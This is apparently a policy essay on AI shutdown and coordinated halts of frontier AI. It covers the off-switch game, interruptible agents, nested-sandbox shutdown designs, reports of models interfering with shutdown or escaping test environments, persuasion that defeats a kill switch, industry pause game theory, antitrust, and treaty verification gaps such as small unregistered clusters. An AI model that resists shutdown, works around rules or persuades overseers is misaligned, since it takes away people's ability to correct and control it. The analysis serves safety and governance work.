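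That is dangerous if the AI's confidence is misplaced. Suppose it estimates the chance of harm at 1 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent, and the human is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The AI would bypass the human and score 7 points on average, whereas deferring would have scored 7.9.

Designers can't solve this by making an AI as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct.

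### What the game leaves out

The original analysis made simplifying assumptions about the AI's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops those assumptions and covers any pattern of belief and error. Its main theorem shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. This more general analysis doesn't remove the need for a reasonably reliable human.

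The game also has only one decision, and the human's response is the AI's only source of information. A real agent could disable the switch, learn what people want in some other way, and then decide whether to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation.

A real supervisor also may not see what the AI sees, a problem that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines. Someone who has a minute to approve an hour of an agent's programming will make more mistakes than someone who can check every line, and in the simple game the AI has less reason to defer to a supervisor who makes more mistakes. As frontier models become harder to monitor, the AI's incentive to defer could therefore weaken, and the people holding the switch could take longer to act.

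The largest gap in the off-switch game is that it assumes an AI that wants what is best for the human without explaining how to build one. An AI that cares only about coffee gains nothing from learning that its owner wants it to stop. The game is therefore best read as an account of what developers should aim for, not as a prediction of how present models will behave.

### Learning from interruptions

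Other researchers have tried to remove the incentive to resist without making the AI uncertain about its goal. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust an AI's goal so that it would accept a shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group could at best make the AI indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Even a small advantage to staying on would then lead the AI to disable the switch.

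In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong instead studied what an AI learns from interruptions. Suppose staff stop a cleaning robot whenever it gets too close to a staircase. The robot receives no reward while it is stopped, so it might learn to clean only when no staff are watching.

Orseau and Armstrong treat each interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour imposed from outside. They show that, with some learning methods, the agent then eventually learns the same behaviour as if nobody had stopped it, provided the interruptions stay within certain limits on frequency. These methods are "off-policy", meaning they estimate the value of the best behaviour even while the agent is doing something else.

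This would let developers interrupt a system during training without teaching it to avoid interruptions. It helps less with a system that already understands its switch and can plan around it, because the proof covers what an agent learns from interruptions, not whether its goal gives it a reason to prevent them.

### An AI whose goal is to be turned off

Russell argues that almost every goal gives an AI a reason to stay on, but the goal of shutting down is an exception. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice. The AI would do the work while it was too weak to shut itself down, and would turn itself off if it became more capable than its developers expected. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have explored a similar idea.

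The design uses two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the developers also lets the AI reach the button. For example, developers worried about internet access could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down the first time it visits. Those worried about manipulation could put the button behind puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating a real person.

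Conitzer sets out conditions under which this would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level such that:

1. an AI at or above the lower level can get out of the inner sandbox;
2. developers test an AI between the two levels before they try anything stronger;
3. that AI gets out and presses the button immediately;
4. developers then stop building stronger AI.

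These are strong assumptions, as Conitzer acknowledges. Developers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and a sudden jump in ability could take a model past the safe range before anyone tested it. The AI would also have to pursue the goal as intended. One trained to complete every task it receives might postpone its shutdown until it finished its other work, perhaps making major changes to the world first. An AI that couldn't reach the button might do something alarming so that its operators would press it.

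OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 is a reason to doubt the fourth condition, because the company patched the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests within two days of an alert. A company using Conitzer's design would face the same temptation to strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown and continue. Conitzer warns of an arms race in which developers do this.

An AI might also work well for years before finding its button, and stop only after people had come to depend on it. To avoid this, Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. Conitzer presents the proposal only as an addition to other safeguards, and it is worth testing as one.

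### Microsoft's draft code

A simpler approach is to tell the model to accept shutdown. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its AI models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

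THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. That would rule out the workarounds on real websites that Anthropic reported in October. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

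A firm rule has one clear advantage over the reasoning in the off-switch game, which is that an AI following the rule accepts a shutdown even when it believes the human is wrong. In the earlier example, deferring to someone who errs half the time is worth only 3.5 points, so on the AI's own estimate, following the rule gives up another 3.5. That loss is reasonable while nobody can check whether the AI's estimate is any good.

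The rule must also specify whose orders count. An agent that obeyed every instruction to stop would be easy to sabotage, since any website could display one. So the agent needs a reliable way to recognise an authorised person, and it must not be able to use doubts about someone's identity as an excuse to continue.

Training is a greater difficulty. Conitzer warns that a trained system may appear to pursue the right objective during evaluation but fail to in other situations. A written rule gives evaluators something definite to test, but passing those tests doesn't guarantee that a much more capable model would follow the rule when it had a strong reason not to.

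### Do present models resist?

Williams (2025) reports in *If AI attempts to take over world* that some models, including Anthropic's Claude, have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Researchers disagree about what this means.

Anthropic's researchers say that making models misbehave is part of making them safer. On this view, developers use tests to draw out bad behaviour so they can correct it, and the results are weak evidence of how often a model would behave that way in ordinary use. A sceptic can add that models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down, so a model in a dramatic test may be continuing a familiar plot.

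In August 2026, Ben Goertzel, the founder of the AI company SingularityNET, gave a different explanation for why some agents had escaped their test environments. He told CNN (2026) that the models are amoral rather than evil and are "just trying to complete their goals". Goertzel wasn't discussing shutdown tests, but the same explanation could apply to them. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is close to Russell's argument, in which a machine resists being switched off only because that would stop it from fetching the coffee.

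The explanations call for different remedies. If models resist because they have an unfinished task, developers can change how training rewards completing tasks. If models are imitating fiction, different training data might help. In an emergency, though, the reason matters little to an operator who can't turn the system off.

Dev Nag, the founder of the AI company QueryPal, told Williams that building shutdown mechanisms teaches AI systems how to resist them. This claim is too broad, because a model can't learn much from a switch it never encounters in training. But it is a sensible warning against repeatedly training a model against the same switch people will rely on later. Orseau and Armstrong's work addresses part of this problem.

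### Hinton's objection

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN in mid-September 2026 that a kill switch won't work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). His reason is that a superintelligent system could persuade people not to use the switch, as reported in ZN.ua's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»*, a Ukrainian article on the interview.

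This is a serious objection, because it applies even if the hardware works perfectly and the AI never touches it. In the off-switch game, an AI that could always talk the human into saying yes would get 7 points from deferring, the same as from acting alone. It would appear to defer, but it would lose the 2 points that came from the human's independent judgement.

Some off switches are harder for an AI to defeat by persuasion. An automatic stop needs no human decision when it triggers, and chips can be made to stop working unless people regularly renew their licences. Key-holders who never communicate with the AI, and who get their information from separate sources, are harder to persuade than an engineer who works with it every day. But people still choose the triggers and renew the licences, so an AI with months to influence them could gradually weaken the safeguards. These measures would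 probably keep a switch working for longer, but not indefinitely.

Hinton would rather change AI's goals. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that in August 2025 Hinton dismissed the idea of keeping AI submissive, arguing that it would be much smarter than people and would find ways around them. He has suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. A year later he told CNN that developers might manage to make AI care about people more than about itself "because we're still in control".

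Benevolence wouldn't be enough to make an AI leave its switch alone, however. An AI that cared deeply about people but was sure it knew best would have the same reason to overrule them as the car on its way to preschool. It would also need to doubt its own judgement or follow a firm rule about accepting shutdown. Developers need a working switch while they find out whether they have built such an AI.

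### If the switch holds only for a time

Nobody knows how long people will be able to rely on an off switch. In an October 2026 interview described in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026, in Chinese), Hinton said there may be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety measures. His estimate is about preparation in general rather than when switches will fail, but it favours measures that can be ready soon. Ansari estimates that licence checks built into chips wouldn't be widespread before late 2031. Companies can improve their shutdown procedures much sooner, and Congress could pass a clear emergency law within months if it wanted to.

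An off switch that will work only for a limited time is also a reason to make decisions earlier. Hinton favours an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers would have to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Regulators would then decide before the model had millions of users who wanted to keep it. But approval before release would come too late for a model that is dangerous while still inside the company, as OpenAI's were in July. The check should therefore come before staff give a model wide access to internal systems.

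Hinton told CNN that independent experts should be able to examine models inside the leading companies, because the public relies too heavily on whistleblowers. In October he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Outside experts could help establish whether a switch still works, which a drill with an older model can't show. A law could require the developer of each new frontier model to show that the switch works even when the model is trying to get around it. A developer that could no longer show this would have to stop building stronger models, as Conitzer's fourth condition requires.

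## Making a halt credible among competing companies

A company that stops building stronger models may not convince its rivals that it has stopped, and in that case they have little reason to stop too.

A company that halts alone loses revenue and market share. Many researchers and start-ups argue that it would also fall behind competitors in countries with fewer rules, according to ThePrint's *Why Anthropic and Open AI want a global AI watchdog* (2026). Rivals therefore expect it to be tempted to continue, and they can't see which jobs its data centres are running. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

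The company can also rewrite its promise. According to the website Live in the Future, Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 committed it to stop development if its models outpaced its safety measures. On 24 February 2026, a new version replaced that commitment with non-binding "public goals". Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone only lets less careful competitors take the lead. That may be true, but the same argument will apply whenever keeping such a promise puts a company at a disadvantage, so rivals should expect other companies to drop their voluntary promises too.

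### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to halt or continue. The numbers show how much each company values the result.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If company B halts, company A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. In either case A gets 1 more by continuing than by halting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

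An agreement to halt changes nothing unless companies are penalised for breaking it. Suppose inspectors have some chance of detecting a company that continues, and any company they detect is penalised. Halting becomes the better choice only when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 1. With a penalty of 5, the chance of detection must exceed 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 1.5, so a company whose rival halts gets 2.5 by continuing and 3 by halting.

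The penalty for cheating has to rise with the value of the lead a company could gain. Favaro and Clark call the incentive to cheat "enormous", because a company that continues while others pause could inherit the lead. If that lead were worth 10 instead of 4, a company that cheated while its rival halted would gain 7, so a penalty of 5 would not deter it even if detection were certain. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 14.

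A rival can impose a penalty of its own by resuming work. Suppose the numbers in the table are monthly. A company that cheats gains an extra 1 for each month that its rival doesn't notice, then loses 2 for each month that both are racing again. After three months of undetected cheating, six weeks of racing would wipe out the gain. But this assumes that the cheating company can't keep its advantage. If three months of secret work produced a model that greatly sped up later research, the rival's response would come too late, so inspectors need to detect cheating quickly as well as reliably.

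### When both companies fear a catastrophe

The first game leaves out the main reason for halting, which is the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe unless both companies halt, and that a catastrophe would reduce each company's payoff by 20, far more than losing the race would. Each company's expected payoff then falls by 2 in every outcome except the one where both halt.

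| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3 each | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| **A continues** | A gets 2, B gets −2 | −1 each |

If B halts, A now does better by halting too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B continues, A still does better by continuing, because halting would lose it the race without reducing the danger. Neither company needs the threat of a penalty to keep its word, but each needs to be confident that the other will halt. On these numbers, A should halt if it thinks B is more likely than not to halt. Inspections would still be useful, mainly by reassuring a company that already wanted to halt.

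Halting alone makes sense only if it reduces the danger enough. Suppose one racing company creates a 10 per cent risk and two create a 20 per cent risk. If B continues, A would get −3 by continuing and −2 by halting, so A should halt whatever B does. With several companies near the frontier, one company's halt would probably reduce the risk by much less. Favaro and Clark say that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would mainly change who is in front.

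The companies also have to agree on how great the danger is. A company that put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent would expect a payoff of 3.6 from continuing alone, so it would still break the agreement if its rival halted. It would lose that incentive only if its estimate rose above 5 per cent. One sceptical company can therefore spoil a halt even if several others are frightened, and each company has to judge from the outside what the others believe.

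### What company leaders said in 2026

In an essay published on 4 June, Favaro and Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development while safety research and public institutions caught up. Clark told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". AI was already doing much of the work of developing AI. By May, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase.

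In the essay, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This promises less than Fortune suggested with its headline that the company was urging a global pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). A company in the second game would reasonably make this promise, but so would a company that expected never to have to keep it, because its rivals control whether the condition is met.

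Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. They can learn far more from current models, and he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

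Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his essay the same day, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

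None of the four men had agreed to a halt. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The four also did not settle how much slower progress should be, when the slowdown would start or who would check it.

Two days later Clark suggested mandatory kill switches, as Hall reports. In July, when Lieu introduced his bill, the law did not require companies to have a way to shut off their models, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). A legal mandate would help with part of the problem, because every company would bear the cost of building and maintaining a switch, but having a switch doesn't give a company a reason to use it while its rivals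 continue.

By early December 2026, no joint halt had followed. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's short waits show that companies will accept some delay, but each company can end its own delay, and the White House accord doesn't provide for a joint halt.

### Are the calls sincere?

A general slowdown could benefit the leading company. If everyone stopped training, it would keep the best product and save the cost of developing the next model. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race in September and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

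Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay is better evidence of concern about safety than a statement alone, because it postpones the money a share sale would raise. But a company can have several reasons for postponing a share sale, and Altman gave the one most flattering to OpenAI.

President Trump's complaint was almost the opposite of Karpf's. He asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The terms of a slowdown determine whether it helps or hurts a company. A freeze protects the leader, but the waiting period Amodei later proposed would mostly hold the leader back.

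A company's willingness to accept terms that would hurt it if it later broke its word is a better test of its sincerity than its willingness to slow down alone. In a post on the night of 12 September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". But in both tables, a company that halts while its rival continues gets its worst result, so a company might refuse whether or not it sincerely wants a halt.

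### Ways to bind a company

The terms of a halt should begin with a trigger set in advance. Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides disputes. "We will stop if our models become too dangerous" specifies none of these. A company could instead promise to stop training within 24 hours if an outside evaluator found that its model copied its own weights out of a sealed environment in at least two of twenty attempts. It could restart only after the evaluator repeated the test on a corrected model and saw no escapes. The company might still dispute the result, but it would have a harder time claiming that the condition had never been met.

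Companies that fear halting alone can make their commitments conditional on others halting too. Anthropic's promise is conditional, but if every company waits for the others to go first, none will halt. Companies could avoid this by signing pledges that all take effect on the same day, once every company on a list has signed. A company that fears a catastrophe risks little by signing, because it doesn't have to halt until the others do. The pledges should list the companies by name, because a phrase like "at or near the frontier" would let a signer argue that some newcomer also counts and hasn't stopped. But requiring every listed company to sign means that one holdout can prevent the halt from starting.

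Such pledges need someone to confirm that everyone has stopped. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. An evaluator inside a company could compare the company's list of running jobs with its electricity use and cloud bills, then tell the other companies only whether it had stopped, not what it had been working on.

But detection alone is not enough. Karpf objects that bank supervisors, the model for embedded evaluators, work only because serious government penalties back them up. The first game supports this objection, since with no penalty for cheating, the expected penalty is zero even if detection is certain. Publicity and a rival's decision to resume work might hurt a cheating company, but neither is a reliable deterrent when cheating could bring a lasting lead.

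If companies published the results of drills like those Miotti proposes, rivals could see whether each company is able to stop. An outsider should choose the date of each drill. Reported failures would be especially informative, since a company has little reason to invent them. But stopping for an afternoon is very little evidence that a company would stop for six months.

A company could give up some control over the decision to halt by signing a contract with its cloud provider. The provider would agree to suspend the company's training capacity when a named evaluator certified that the trigger had occurred. Customers could keep using existing models if the contract covered only training. The company and the provider could still agree to cancel the contract, so it should require the evaluator's consent to any change. The provider can't suspend training in data centres that the company owns.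 A provider that develops its own models, as Google and Microsoft do, would also have an interest in whether a rival stopped.

The company could also place a large deposit with a third party, which it would forfeit if it broke the halt. In the first game, if inspectors detect one violation in four, a deposit worth more than 4 would be enough. For a company worth close to $1 trillion, an adequate deposit might be too large to be practical. Letting the other signers resume immediately after a violation would be cheaper, and it helps most if the evaluator reports within days.

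### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett combined several of these devices in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
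5. Developers resume only after reaching set safety thresholds.

The weakest version of a coordinated pause relies on public pressure. In stronger versions, developers sign an agreement or share a single auditor whose findings apply to all of them. In the strongest, the law requires both testing and pausing.

The scheme is more practical than a permanent halt because it stops only related work and specifies how that work can resume. Since rivals pause too, a developer that reports a failure falls less far behind. But it still loses time and money, which gives it a reason to choose easy tests or not look very hard. A shared auditor would reduce that problem if developers couldn't choose the tests. However, the auditor's mistakes would do more harm, because one false alarm could interrupt work at every company.

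Alaga and Schuett identified competition law as a serious obstacle, and in September 2026 it became a practical one.

### When rivals agree to stop

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors usually break it by fixing prices or dividing up customers. An agreement to stop improving their products also reduces competition, even if its purpose is safety.

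On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

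Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. It also cites the open letter that AI employees signed in July. On those statements alone, the case looks weak, because four leaders endorsed a direction without settling any terms. A real joint halt would give the plaintiffs the dates, conditions and signatures they now lack.

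The measures that make a halt credible also make it look more like a cartel. Companies that fix prices face the same dilemma as companies that agree to halt, since each does better by secretly breaking the agreement. They too need ways to detect and punish cheating. A monitored agreement with penalties would therefore bind the companies but carry much more legal risk than a vague statement of shared concern, which is fairly safe legally but doesn't bind anyone.

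Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. One member of an expert panel assembled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thought the usual "rule of reason", under which courts examine an agreement's overall effect on competition, could handle legitimate cooperation.

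Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. They may have been talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share test methods or adopt similar safeguards without agreeing to release fewer products. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A joint limit on the pace of development is much harder to defend under antitrust law.

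An antitrust exemption has some support in Congress. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

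Critics of the industry's power oppose an exemption too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Most of the Chamber's contributors also opposed a formal exemption. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Most of them wanted guidance instead. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. This suits a detailed agreement on halting, because officials could examine the trigger, the time limit and the information companies would exchange. They could object to a term that let companies discuss prices or shut out a newcomer. But a letter would not prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'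 case, and it would help in an emergency only if the agencies answered quickly.

A law requiring every frontier developer to halt under stated conditions would be legally safer for the companies than an agreement among themselves, because they would be obeying the government. It could also subject companies that would never sign a voluntary pledge to the penalties that the first game requires. Without such a law, the most defensible arrangement is probably a short halt with a published trigger. The Justice Department would review the arrangement beforehand, and an independent evaluator would monitor it so that the companies exchange as little information as possible.

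## Making a halt credible across borders

An American law that halted AI developers would not bind a laboratory in China, so a government that halts its own companies needs another way to find out whether foreign ones have stopped too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

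Under a complete draft treaty written at MIRI, the United States and China would halt together, check each other's compliance and bring in other countries. The halt would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of calculations used in training. It has three thresholds:

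- Above 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to review, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10<sup>23</sup>, nobody may give further training to a model that existed before the treaty.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, nobody may train a model at all, apart from approved exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

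Companies could keep running their existing models. But the top threshold is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about three times more calculations to train than it allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two other proposals that would start the ban at 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times higher. The low threshold leaves a margin for better algorithms, but it would also stop many more developers, which makes the treaty harder to agree on.

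The draft controls chips to enforce these limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

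Two bodies would run the treaty. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work but, unlike the proposed MAGIC consortium, would not develop advanced AI itself. The technical body's head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

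The most unusual part of the treaty is a ban on some research. A limit on computing power alone would leave people free to find algorithms that need less of it. The draft therefore restricts work on more capable general models, more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

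It has also become harder to check since they wrote the draft. AI now does much of the work of developing AI, so a small team with many agents might make progress that once took hundreds of people. Interviews would reveal less about a project whose researchers were mostly copies of a model.

### Inspecting a suspicious building

A country that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

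The council's voting rule is a serious flaw. Approving an inspection requires consensus, and the draft doesn't exclude the accused country from the vote, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own building. Either power could stop the other's declared training runs by withholding its inspector's approval, but neither could force an inspection of an undeclared site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote against it. The MIRI draft would be more credible with the same rule.

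The other country would at least learn something from a veto, and it could still use its own spies and satellites. The draft forbids interference with them.

An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. A country with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could also act alone, using cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes if milder measures failed or there was no time for them. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

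Members could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling their large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such promises are hard to enforce, as North Korea showed when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest that countries wanting more certainty could put "killswitches" in each other's clusters, or use chips that need licences from several governments.

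### How long would a small cluster need?

The registration limit and the training limits have to fit together, or people could do banned training on chips that nobody monitors. The draft assumes that chips use a fast, low-precision format and achieve half their peak speed. Each H100 then performs about 989 trillion calculations a second, so 16 of them would take about 7.3 days to reach the 10<sup>22</sup> threshold. Reaching the other two thresholds would take ten and a hundred times as long.

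| H100 chips | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> | Time to 10<sup>23</sup> | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

Someone with an unregistered cluster of 16 chips could pass the reporting threshold in about a week and break the ban on retraining old models in ten weeks. Only the top threshold is well protected, because reaching it would take two years and few people would wait that long. Four such clusters working together would reach it in six months. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips with fast connections as one cluster and by banning research into training across separate sites.

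Better algorithms would weaken even the top limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If the research ban failed and this trend continued, after one year 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10<sup>24</sup>-calculation model in eight months, and after two years in 81 days. After a little more than four years, the run would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, and nobody would have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which delivered about two years' worth at once.

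Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. The draft concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much just by running. METR's October study of Anthropic suggests that this is no longer true. If so, inspectors would also need to check what existing models are working on, which Scher and colleagues warn could become very expensive or even impossible.

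Critics also say that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. MIRI replies that many policies lack support until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure suddenly creates it. That is a reason to have a draft ready, but the crisis might come too late for the treaty to be enforceable.

### Finding chips and checking what they do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) divides the inspectors' job into checking the computing a country declares and making sure it has no undeclared computing. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a country trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once.

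Declared sites are much easier to verify than undeclared ones. Inspectors can work inside the building, compare its power use and network traffic with the operator's account, and rerun some of the jobs to see whether they get the same result. They can also replace the cables between chips with slower ones, which are fast enough for running existing models but too slow for the usual way of training large ones. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the chips turned off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these methods would prevent violations at a site that inspectors know about, because in the worst case someone can cut the power to the whole building.

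Hidden sites are harder to deal with. Large ones can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated search found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on that single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

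Electricity records have a similar limit, because smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. A country could use the records to choose which buildings to inspect, but the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and with 20 challenge inspections a year the country could not visit every candidate.

Sales records offer another way to estimate how large a secret cluster could be. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is an upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, but it is too high to be very reassuring.

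Whistleblowers could report a site that leaves no visible trace. The MIRI draft would offer them asylum and cancel any contract that required their silence. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate such programmes as highly feasible within a year. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about the site. Suppose each of them has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63 per cent, if 200 people know, but less than 10 per cent if only 20 do.

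| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Who bought new chips, and where they went | Smuggled chips and older ones with no known owner | Partly |
| Satellites | Large buildings with heavy cooling | Most sites below about 10,000 chips, and what any chips are doing | Yes, for large sites |
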